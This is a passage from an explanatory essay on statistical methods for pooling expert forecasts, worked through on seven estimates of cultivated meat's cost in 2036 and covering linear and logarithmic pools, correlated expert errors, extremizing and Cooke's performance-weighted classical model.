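| F | $20 | $15–30 | 0.27 | 27% |
| G | $8 | $4–12 | 0.43 | 11% |

Pooling the fitted distributions gives these results:

| Rule | Median | 80% interval | Below $10 | Below $25 | Above $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | $29 | $6.50–101 | 17% | 44% | 10% |
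| Logarithmic pool | $31 | $19–50 | 0.1% | 28% | 0.1% |
| Quantile averaging, log scale | $27.50 | $14–54 | 3% | 43% | 0.7% |

The medians are within $4 of one another, but the tails are very different. The linear pool gives a one in six chance that cultivated meat will cost less than $10, while the logarithmic pool gives almost no chance. This difference matters to a donor who thinks cultivated meat will displace much farmed chicken only below that price. E puts the chance at 50% and G at about 70%, but the logarithmic pool nearly eliminates it because the other five experts consider it extremely unlikely.

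The linear pool has three peaks on a logarithmic axis, near $8, $22 and $60. A summary of "$29, with an interval from $6.50 to $101" omits them. Only B's median is within $5 of $30, but someone who read the summary might think that most respondents expected a cost of around $30.

The difference is larger for the expected cost, which an analyst might need to estimate a subsidy. The mean is about $45 with the linear pool, $33 with the logarithmic pool and $32 with quantile averaging on the log scale. The linear pool's mean is higher because it keeps the upper tails of C, D and E.

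The scale matters for quantile averaging too. Averaging the stated answers in dollars gives a median of $39, compared with $27.50 on the log scale, and an interval from $26 to $79. C's $100 pulls the dollar average up, while on the log scale the low answers of E and G balance it. An analyst should therefore say which scale the average uses.

Quantile averaging has a practical advantage, however, because it doesn't need fitted curves. The lognormal fits distort some of the answers, C's most of all. Averaging the logarithms of the stated bounds gives an interval from about $15 to $57, a little higher than the $14 to $54 from the fits.

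These answers also show that the respondents are overconfident as a group, even though nobody knows the cost in 2036. No cost lies within more than five of the seven intervals, and only exactly $30 lies within five. On the log scale, the disagreement D is 0.76 and the average stated variance S is 0.45. The average squared error can't be smaller than D, so it will exceed S whatever the cost turns out to be. Without E, whose interval is exceptionally wide, D is about five times S.

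The respondents may have estimated the costs of somewhat different things, in which case part of the gap between their answers comes from the question. But if all seven estimated the same quantity, their intervals are too narrow on average. This favours the linear pool, which widens with disagreement. The logarithmic pool does the opposite of what is needed by giving the most influence to F, who has the narrowest interval.

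### Adding an eighth answer

An eighth respondent, "FN", gave $1 per kilogram without an interval. Adding this answer to the other seven lowers the geometric mean of the medians by about a third, from $27.50 to $18. The middle answer falls only from $25 to $22.50. It would have fallen by the same amount if FN had said $15, because it depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it.

The analyst has to invent a width to include FN in a pooled distribution. The table shows the pooled median with The Unjournal's default, σ = 1.0, and with the narrowest and widest settings it offers.

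| Rule | Without FN | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | $29 | $24 | $24 | $25 |
| Logarithmic pool | $31 | $17 | $29 | $30 |
| Quantile averaging, log scale | $27.50 | $18 | $18 | $18 |

In the logarithmic pool, the width the analyst invents for FN's distribution matters more than FN's answer. If the analyst assumes that FN is very sure of $1, the pooled median nearly halves. If the analyst assumes that FN is very unsure, the answer has little effect. The linear pool's median hardly depends on the width, though the lower end of its interval drops from $6.50 to between $1 and $2. With so few answers, one respondent can largely determine one end of a linear pool's interval.

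An error in a genuine interval has a similar effect. If G corrected the mistake in the growth medium formula, moved the estimate to about $15 and kept the interval's relative width, the lower end of the linear pool would rise from $6.50 to about $10, while the geometric mean of the seven medians would rise only to $30. Asking G to reconsider might therefore improve the forecast more than a better pooling rule would.

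The published answers also leave out at least one that The Unjournal received. Its workshop summary quotes an anonymous participant who estimated $5. Adding this estimate to the other eight would lower the geometric mean to about $16 and the middle answer to $20.

The Unjournal planned a second round in which participants could revise their estimates after the workshop, but it has not published any revised answers. Its summary still lists the pooled results as "coming soon", and its analysis page shows no responses after 12 May 2026 and no participant who answered twice. The seven answers above are therefore all first answers, two of them submitted after the workshop.

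### Medians and trimming

The median, or middle answer, has long appealed to people who worry about outliers. Francis Galton recommended it in 1907 after studying 787 guesses of an ox's weight, where the median was within nine pounds of the true weight. For single-number forecasts, however, Wang and colleagues find little agreement on whether the median or the mean is more accurate.

Analysts can also take the median of whole distributions. For each possible cost, they take the median of the experts' probabilities that the true cost is at or below it. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median cost at each percentile gives the same result. It also shows that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated, which is the case in which the linear pool is too wide.

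The median of the seven fitted distributions is centered on $25, with an 80% interval from $17 to $71. It gives only a 0.2% chance of a cost below $10, although two of the seven experts put that chance at 50% or more. With seven experts, the views of a minority of three can have no effect on the median. This limits the influence of a careless answer, but also that of an expert who has noticed something the others missed.

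As a compromise, the analyst can trim the set of distributions before averaging. In exterior trimming, the analyst removes the distributions with the lowest and highest means. Removing G and C leaves a linear pool with a median of $29 and an interval from $10 to $77. In interior trimming, the analyst removes the distributions in the middle, which makes the pool wider. Wang and colleagues describe exterior trimming as a remedy for pools that are too wide and interior trimming for those that are too narrow.

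Exterior trimming is hard to justify for the cultivated-meat answers. The experts' disagreement suggests that they are overconfident, and trimming would narrow the pool. C and G also gave substantive reasons for their figures. If G's figure is wrong, the error is in the formula, and a rule of removing every lowest answer would also remove correct ones.

### How the rules perform in tests

The most accurate rule depends on how overconfident the experts are and how much they disagree. Researchers can't identify it from theory, so they have compared the rules on forecasts whose outcomes are known.

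Lichtendahl and colleagues used data from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for ranges of economic growth and inflation. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) reports that quantile averaging beat the linear pool both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the shape of the quantile-averaged distribution, which has less probability in the far tails than the linear pool and more at a moderate distance from the centre.

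Later tests were less favourable. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, returned to the same survey with data up to the end of 2023 and added three other sources:

- **European economic forecasts:** 100 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey, typically with about 50 forecasters.
- **Covid deaths:** weekly forecasts from competing research teams for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, between June 2020 and January 2022.
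- **Electricity prices:** day-ahead forecasts for the Nordic market from two to four statistical models.

Each pooled forecast was scored with a measure that penalises both missing the outcome and being needlessly wide. The table compares quantile averaging with the linear pool on this measure.

| Forecasts | Quantile averaging, compared with the linear pool |
|---|---|
| US inflation | 1.4% better |
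| US economic growth | 0.2% worse |
| European economic growth | 1.3% worse |
| European inflation | 1.6% worse |
| European unemployment | 2.9% worse |
| Covid deaths, US total | 5.5% better |
| Covid deaths, average of all 52 series | 5.0% worse |
| Electricity prices | 1.2–2.6% worse |

Most of these differences are small, and the better rule varies even within one dataset. For Covid deaths, simple methods that limit the effect of outliers did well. Averaged over all 52 series, the median of the distributions scored 1.9% better than the plain linear pool, and a linear pool with exterior trimming scored 2.8% better, the best result of any method tested. But the researchers used each series' past results to choose how much to trim, and a single cost forecast for 2036 has no past results to use.

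Taylor and Meng propose angular averaging, a rule between the linear pool and quantile averaging. On a graph of the experts' cumulative distributions, the linear pool averages the curves vertically, quantile averaging does so horizontally, and angular averaging does so along a slanted line. When the researchers tuned the angle on past data, angular averaging slightly outperformed both simpler rules in most of their tests. Without tuning, a 45° line was 0.2% better than the linear pool for Covid deaths and a steeper line was 1.4% better, but nobody could have known beforehand that the steeper line would do better.

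Technology cost forecasters don't get regular feedback, unlike economists who answer a survey every quarter or teams that forecast deaths every week, so evidence from one-off expert judgement is more relevant. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the rules in 49 expert elicitations carried out after 2006, testing whether each study's pooled distributions were consistent with the true values.

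At the 5% level, the calibration test rejected quantile averaging in 28 of the 49 studies and the equal-weight linear pool in two. A perfectly calibrated rule would fail about two or three of the 49 tests by chance. At the stricter 0.1% level, quantile averaging failed in 15 studies and the linear pool in one. Quantile averaging gave the narrowest distributions, but they were often too narrow to be well calibrated.

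A test of calibration alone doesn't reward precision, so Cooke's result doesn't show that the linear pool would also win by two dozen studies on a score like Taylor and Meng's. But Taylor and Meng note that earlier work by Cooke and others on expert judgements found the linear pool noticeably more accurate. None of these tests gives much support to the logarithmic pool. Wang and colleagues cite one comparison that included it. In that 2017 study, Busetti found that quantile averaging did better than both the linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases.

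The linear pool is the best starting point for the cultivated-meat answers, because Cooke's studies resemble the workshop more closely than the economic surveys do and because the respondents' intervals are too narrow to account for their disagreement. But almost all of the pool's 17% chance of a cost below $10 comes from E's "vibes" and G's mistaken formula. A donor whose decision depends on that figure should go back to those two respondents before relying on it.

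## Experts who share the same information

Pooling rules average the experts' opinions, while Bayesian combination treats each answer as a measurement of the true cost, with some error. The analyst specifies how large the errors are likely to be and how they are related, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability distribution for the cost. The result depends heavily on whether the experts' errors are independent, and independence is doubtful if they all read the same studies.

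### Adding up independent measurements

The model works with logarithms of cost. If θ is the logarithm of the true cost and yᵢ is the logarithm of expert i's median, then:

yᵢ = θ + eᵢ

The error eᵢ averages zero and has a standard deviation of σᵢ, which the analyst takes from the width of the expert's interval. If the errors are normal and independent, the probability of getting all the answers is the product of their separate probabilities. As a function of θ, this product is proportional to:

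exp(−½ × [(y₁ − θ)²/σ₁² + … + (yₙ − θ)²/σₙ²])

This is another normal curve. If the analyst had no strong view about the cost beforehand, it describes what the analyst should believe after hearing the experts. Its centre μ and total precision P are easiest to write with each expert's precision, pᵢ = 1/σᵢ²:

P = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

μ = (p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + pₙyₙ) / P

The combined standard deviation is 1/√P. Because precisions add, four equally good experts have half the standard deviation of one.

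The precisions of the seven cultivated-meat answers with intervals add up to about 50, so the standard deviation is 0.14. The combined median is $31 per kilogram, with an 80% interval of only $26 to $37. The logarithmic pool has the same median but averages the precisions instead of adding them, so its interval is $19 to $50.

No respondent gave a median between $26 and $37. The model gives about a 6% chance of a cost below $25, although four of the seven medians are $25 or less. The Unjournal offers this method on its analysis page but says it is appropriate only if respondents estimate the same quantity and their errors are uncorrelated.

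### Testing the seven answers

The analyst can check whether the experts disagree more than their stated intervals allow. For each answer, the analyst divides the distance from the combined centre by that expert's standard deviation and squares the result, then adds up the squares. If the model is right, the sum for n experts follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so it averages six for seven experts.

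| Answer | Median | Precision | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| B | $25 | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| C | $100 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| D | $60 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| E | $10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| F | $20 | 13.7 | 2.6 |
| G | $8 | 5.4 | 10.0 |

The sum is 28.3. If the model were right, a sum this large would occur about once in 12,000 panels.

Overconfidence could explain the result, but the intervals would have to be about 2.2 times as wide on the log scale to bring the sum down to six. B's fitted interval of $17 to $37, for example, would become $10.50 to $60. Bias or different readings of the question could also explain it, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

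G's arithmetic mistake isn't enough to explain the result. If G's median were $15, with the same relative width, the sum would still be 21, which has a probability of about 0.2%. Without C and G, the other five answers pass the test, but removing the highest and lowest answers makes almost any panel look more consistent.

One correction, often used when combining medical trials, is to assume that each expert's estimate has an additional error beyond the one they stated. The analyst chooses the size of this error to match how much the experts disagree. For these answers, the median stays at $31 and the interval widens to $20–$48.

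This repair still assumes that the additional errors are independent. The test can't check that assumption, because it measures only how far the experts' estimates are from one another. If all seven had doubled their medians and kept the same relative widths, the sum would still be 28.3.

### What correlated experts are worth

The correlation r between two experts' errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the experts always make the same error. Suppose n equally good experts have errors with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average error is:

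σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this loss of information and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". With r = 0.5, seven experts are worth 1.75 independent ones, and no number of experts can be worth more than two, because m approaches 1/r as n grows. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same formula and limit for experts who give probabilities of events.

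When experts' errors are correlated, their disagreement also understates the size of those errors, because a shared error moves all the answers together. The expected variance among the experts' log medians is σ²(1 − r). The seven answers have a variance of 0.88, so if r is 0.5, σ² must be about 1.76. The table applies this reasoning with equal weights, so the median is $27.50 in every row.

| r | Worth of 7 experts | Worth of 20 experts | Upper limit | 80% interval for the seven answers |
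|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 20 | None | $17–43 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 10 | $15–50 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | $11–68 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 2 | $8–100 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | $4–183 |

Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because seven answers give only a rough estimate of the variance.

### Where shared errors come from

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) attributes correlated errors to common sources of information and similar forecasting methods. It also models experts who see some colleagues' forecasts before giving their own, which can also spread errors.

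The workshop participants had many sources in common. The Unjournal's *Resources & Readings* (2026) offered them all the same few cost studies, including Humbird's and Pasitka's, as optional reading. It lists GFI as the most prolific publisher of supply-chain data on cultivated meat and includes a request for sources from elsewhere. B and D work at GFI, and E and G are at Tufts University. Colleagues can still give different answers, as B and D did, but even experts outside GFI may rely on its figures.

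A shared assumption about how much growth medium is needed per kilogram of meat could bias several estimates in the same direction. F assumed about 20 litres, G's process works out at about 15, and the anonymous participant who estimated $5 also mentioned about 20. The reading list cites a comment by Swartz, Nahmias and Tuomisto that gives recent figures of 65 to 120 litres. Producers may well use less by 2036. But if they still need 65 litres, F's medium will cost about $19.50 per kilogram of meat instead of $6, and G's $32.50 instead of about $7.40. All three estimates would then be too low, and so would their average.

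Company claims can have the same effect. The anonymous participant cited companies' targets of $0.10 to $0.20 per litre of medium, and E wrote that validating industry claims would strongly influence the estimate. Respondents may also share assumptions about investment. If most expected funding to recover and it doesn't, their estimates will probably be wrong in the same direction.

### Estimating the correlation

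Analysts can estimate r by asking the same experts many questions with known answers. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) did this with data from 28 expert panels assembled by Delft University of Technology. For each question, they recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value and calculated how often pairs of experts erred in the same direction.

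In a nuclear safety study where eight experts answered 23 test questions, the correlation between two experts' errors averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 across pairs. Among five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents, the average was 0.32. These correlations are based only on the direction of each error. If the errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, a correlation of 0.55 between directions corresponds to roughly 0.75 between the errors themselves. With either correlation, the eight nuclear experts together provided less information than two independent experts would.

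Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels they tested, which they considered weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. However, the result depended strongly on the number of test questions. They rejected independence in 10 of the 11 panels with at least 19 questions and in two of the 15 with fewer. The panels with fewer questions may have had correlated errors that the test couldn't detect.

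Researchers can measure the correlation more precisely when answers are easy to collect and check. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on about 1,000 items and found an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

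The cost of cultivated meat in 2036 will give only one error per expert, which is not enough to estimate how correlated the experts' errors are. The workshop form had no questions with known answers. Adding some would have helped, but experts who make independent errors about today's amino acid prices may still share an assumption about investment in 2036.

The remaining option is to estimate the correlations between experts' errors by judgement. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that correlations people stated directly varied less than those derived by other assessment methods. Experience with the variables also helped somewhat. But judging how two familiar variables move together is easier than judging how seven people's forecasting errors do. Given the shared sources and the two Delft panels, an analyst could start with correlations from about 0.3 to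 0.7 for the workshop and check whether the decision changes across that range.

### Larger panels or more varied ones

If r is 0.5, increasing the panel from seven experts to 20 raises its equivalent number of independent experts only from 1.75 to 1.9. Reducing r to 0.3 with the original seven raises it to 2.5, more than a panel of any size could reach at r = 0.5. Adding someone with different evidence, such as records from an operating plant, is therefore usually better than adding another person who knows the published cost studies. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that, when combining judgements of correlations, there were diminishing returns both to adding experts and to asking the same expert in more ways.

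An automatically generated summary of The Unjournal's *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, an evaluation of Rethink Priorities' forecasts, recommends larger panels with mixed expertise and sources beyond the early cost studies. If r is high, drawing on those other sources matters more than the size of the panel. But variety doesn't always help, since Wang and colleagues warn that adding inaccurate forecasts can make the combination worse. An uninformed respondent's errors may be independent simply because they have little to do with the technology.

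### Extremizing

When experts have different evidence, an average can be too cautious. Suppose two experts start from a 50% chance that a plant will meet its cost target, and each finds evidence that raises the chance to two-thirds. If they found the same evidence, the combined probability should stay at two-thirds. If the evidence is independent, each piece doubles the odds, so the combined odds are four to one, a probability of 80%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives the same two figures for high and low overlap of information.

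Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from the middle to correct for this caution. A common formula is:

p′ = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

Here p is the pooled probability and a is greater than 1. The formula moves p further from 50%, which makes sense only if the experts would have started near 50% without their own evidence.

Cost estimates can need a similar correction. Suppose two engineers start from a published estimate of $30 per kilogram, and each lowers it to $20 based on separate evidence. If each engineer's evidence carries as much weight as the published estimate, combining all three on the log scale gives about $17.50. This is lower than the $20 average of their answers, which counts the published estimate twice.

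*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that weighted averages of forecasts are underconfident, especially when the forecasters use very different information. It also finds that forecasts from people who work closely together need little extremizing. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that forecasts from teams of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, often need very little or no extremizing.

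Extremizing the cultivated-meat answers would be risky. With a = 1.5, it would cut the linear pool's 17% chance of a cost below $10 to about 8%. Because the respondents shared many sources, moving the probability further from 50% would probably add to their overconfidence.

### Simple averages or a fitted model

The general Bayesian model can give each expert a different error variance and each pair of experts a different correlation. Seven experts would require seven variances and 21 correlations, plus any terms for bias. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops such a model and finds that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to dependence between experts.

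The seven answers can produce odd results. If the analyst accepts the stated intervals, although the chi-square test rejects them, and sets every correlation to 0.5, the best-fitting weights are 50% for F and −9% for E. A negative weight means that raising E's estimate would lower the combined one. The model effectively uses E, whose interval is very wide, to estimate the shared error and subtract it from the other answers. The combined estimate is $32, with an interval of $24 to $42. Increasing the correlation to 0.8 narrows the interval to $26 to $40, because the model then treats more of the error as shared and removable.

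Fitted models have also done poorly in practice. Kallen and Cooke put the average correlations from two panels, one from a nuclear study and one on office rents, into a Bayesian model and compared its calibration with that of an equal-weight pool. In the nuclear study, the model scored 0.0001 and the pool 0.15, where higher is better. For office rents, the model scored 0.02 and the pool 0.12. The model's distributions were much narrower than the pool's in both cases. Kallen and Cooke suggest that modelling the dependence differently might work better.

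The wider forecasting literature contains similar findings. Wang and colleagues describe a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages often beat weighted averages that should be better in theory. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series. Estimating the weights introduces errors, which can exceed the benefit of using them.

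A Bayesian can reply that this evidence mostly concerns single-number forecasts, where only the centre matters. If experts are equally good and equally correlated, equal weights are best however strong the correlation is. But the width of the combined distribution still depends on the correlation, so an analyst who reports an interval has to make an assumption about how correlated the experts are. With a model, others can see that assumption and change it.

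Kahn's simulations support parts of both arguments. Kahn generated ten artificial experts and 500 yes-or-no events, then fitted a model to half the events. When the experts' errors were independent, the fitted model clearly beat simple averages. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the two were about equally accurate. A rule that assumed independence did well only when the errors were independent, and its scores fell sharply as the correlation and the number of experts increased. Cost analysts rarely have 250 past outcomes to learn from, and their experts probably do share errors, so the conditions that favour a fitted model are mostly absent.

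An equal-weight linear pool remains the better main estimate for the cultivated-meat answers, with a simple one-correlation model as a check on its width. The pool's interval of $6.50 to $101 is close to the model's $8 to $100 when r is 0.5. The match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the pool isn't unreasonably wide for experts who share so much of their information.

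## Weighting experts by their performance on test questions

Equal weights make sense when an analyst can't tell which experts judge uncertainty well. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the classical model to find out. Experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the questions the analyst wants answered, and those whose percentiles better fit the true answers to the test questions get more weight. Their judgments are still combined in a linear pool, but with unequal weights.

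### How test answers become weights

A test question is one whose answer the experts don't know when they respond, but the analyst already has or will soon get. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. In the simplest version of the method, experts give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every question. These divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

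**Statistical accuracy** measures how well the true answers fit those probabilities. The analyst counts how many true answers fall in each interval and calculates:

r = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in interval i, and pᵢ is that interval's stated probability. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. r is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The accuracy score is a p-value, the probability of an r at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the expert's misses.

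**Information** measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst takes the range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and adds a margin at each end. If gᵢ is the share of this range that lies in interval i, the information score for the question is:

I = p₁ ln(p₁/g₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/g₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/g₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/g₄)

The analyst averages I over the test questions. Narrower intervals score higher, whether or not they contain the true value. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the analyst can measure the range on a logarithmic scale.

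An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off. Accuracy usually dominates this product. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore can't make up for frequent misses by giving very narrow intervals.

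The cut-off ensures that, in the long run, experts get the highest expected score only by stating what they believe, but the theory doesn't determine where to set it. Some analysts use 0.05 or 0.01, and others set it low enough to include everyone. A third option is to try every cut-off and keep the one that gives the pooled distribution the best score, which typically gives weight to only one or two experts.

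### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose a cautious expert and a confident one give the same medians on ten test questions, but the confident expert's 90% intervals are half as wide. The range for each question is centred on the shared median and is about twice as wide as the cautious expert's interval.

| | Expected | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
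| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| r | | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Accuracy score | | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy × information | | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| Weight | | 95% | 5% |

The confident expert has more than twice the information score but gets only 5% of the weight, because half of the true answers fell outside intervals that should have contained 90% of them. With a cut-off of 0.05, this expert would get no weight.

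Information still matters, because the accuracy score can't identify an expert whose intervals are far too wide from only ten questions. If five true answers fell above the expert's medians, five fell below, and all ten fell inside the intervals, the accuracy score would be 0.55, however wide the intervals were.

The result is also sensitive to a few answers. If two of the confident expert's five misses, one above the interval and one below, had fallen just inside it, the expert's accuracy score would have been 0.31 and the weight 54%. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can identify only large differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise that doesn't overburden them.

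In such a small panel, the margin also affects the weights. If the analyst added only a tenth of the range at each end, the cautious expert's intervals would fill most of the range and seem almost uninformative. Without a cut-off, the confident expert's weight would then rise to about a third.

### Results from past panels

Experts often differ widely in how accurately they answer test questions. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* covers 49 studies with 530 experts, of whom only 140 had an accuracy score above 0.05. But most panels had one or two people who did well. In the studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

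In the magazine Resources, Cooke gives an example from a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, but the average of the 48 experts' medians was more than 500. The equal-weight pool had a median of 286 and a 90% interval from 1 to 4,769, while the performance-weighted pool had a median of 230 and a 90% interval from 60 to 350.

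*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared medians in the same way for 570 test questions. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool. The pools' errors were therefore about 39% and 32% smaller, although the paper describes these reductions as 65% and 46%. Most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions instead of medians, since performance weights made the error only about 12% smaller than equal weights did.

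The best expert in a panel may just have been lucky. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the panel's members, which removes any lasting difference between people, and repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were only luck, the real best expert should have outscored 70% of the reshuffled best experts in about 15 of the 49 studies, but this happened in 31. Some experts therefore seem to be consistently better than others, at least within one set of questions.

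### The objection that the tests flatter the method

The weights that gave such a good answer to the salmonella question were based partly on that question. A method that favours the people who did best on a set of questions will naturally look good on those questions. In Cooke's list of 58 studies, performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 53, but every comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

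Clemen raised the objection in 2008 and tried a fairer test. He removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and then used those weights to predict the removed question's answer. As Colson and Cooke recount, performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and later to 40, and found that performance weighting did worse on questions it hadn't been fitted to.

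However, removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose the analyst removes a question on which the confident expert's interval was too low. That expert now has four misses in nine questions instead of five in ten, and their accuracy score rises from 0.014 to 0.063. The expert therefore gets more weight in the prediction for the question they got wrong.

Later researchers removed larger groups of questions. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the older studies and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions repeatedly reuse the same answers, so their large number adds little certainty.

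Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to make this split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the probability of this result would be 0.001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42.

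There is strong evidence that performance weighting improves the combined score, but the improvement comes from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. But two or three held-out questions can rarely reveal moderate overconfidence, so the test may understate how much accuracy is lost with narrower distributions. An analyst who mainly wants to avoid ruling out the true cost has less reason to accept lower accuracy in exchange for narrower distributions.

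The advantage also depends on the panel, because performance weighting can identify a well-calibrated expert but helps little if there isn't one. Across the 49 studies, the combined score with performance weights was typically 1.63 times the score with equal weights. The ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was lower.

### Does good calibration today carry over to 2036?

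An analyst who uses these weights to forecast costs has to assume that experts who are well calibrated on questions whose answers are known today will also be well calibrated about a cost in ten or thirty years. The tests above can't show whether this is true, because they use performance on some test questions to predict performance on others of the same kind. Colson and Cooke note that analysts rarely observe the quantities they want to know.

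Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In 1988, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their performance on questions from their own field. Practitioners of the classical model therefore take test questions from the experts' field. But questions about current prices may differ as much from questions about costs in 2036 as general-knowledge questions do from engineering ones. An engineer who buys growth medium every month can give a narrow and accurate interval for its price today without knowing whether investors will pay for a large plant.

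A poor test result may still be informative. An expert whose intervals are too narrow for prices that suppliers already quote has probably allowed too little for surprises over the next decade. A good result on current prices is weaker evidence, because the 2036 question adds kinds of uncertainty that the test leaves out. It would therefore be safer to use a test to reduce the weight of clearly overconfident experts than to give nearly all the weight to the top scorer.

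The choice would greatly affect the forecast for cultivated meat. The median would be $20 per kilogram if the weighting left only respondent F, and $60 if it left only respondent D. Performance weights can't correct an error that all the experts share, such as too much optimism about investment.

Analysts have nevertheless used the method for very distant forecasts. Cooke's list includes a study called GDP2300, in which nine experts on economic growth answered 11 test questions. Analysts can't check until 2300 whether the experts with the most weight were right about that year.

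### Good test questions for a technology's cost

A good test question draws on the same knowledge as the forecast, and the experts can't simply look up the answer. The amino acid prices that GFI gathered from suppliers would have been ideal for cultivated meat. If The Unjournal had asked experts for percentiles before GFI published the prices in December 2025, it could have seen who shared Humbird's overestimate and whose intervals allowed for much lower prices. Experts can now read those figures, so an analyst would need new quotes that nobody has published. Other possible questions are:

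- What will a supplier charge per gram for a particular growth factor at the end of 2027?
- How much will investors put into cultivated-meat companies in 2027?
- What will a litre of growth medium cost at an existing pilot plant next year, according to accounts that the company shows the analyst in confidence?

The question about investment is particularly useful because it tests an assumption that many cost forecasts share. For energy technologies, an analyst could ask experts to estimate next year's average price of solar modules, or the final construction cost of a nuclear plant that is nearly finished. Asking about both current facts and outcomes one or two years ahead would also show whether the experts' calibration gets worse as the horizon lengthens.

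The Unjournal already has some questions for such a test. Its list of "pivotal questions", *PQs*, includes the capacity of the largest cultivated-meat plant by January 2030. The cost question on Metaculus has entries for the end of 2026 and 2027, but these may have no clear answer if no large plant exists by then. In another version, The Unjournal counts plants that produce as little as 100 tonnes a year, a size companies could reach much sooner than 2,000 tonnes.

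None of the 49 studies in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* is listed as being about the future cost of a new technology. The nearest are studies of oil prices, food prices after Brexit and the costs of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Bistline's gas turbine interviews included one part of the method, warm-up questions on the same technology, but they were about efficiency rather than cost. The workshop form had no test questions, so The Unjournal couldn't have calculated performance weights.

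### Rewarding forecasters who predict one another

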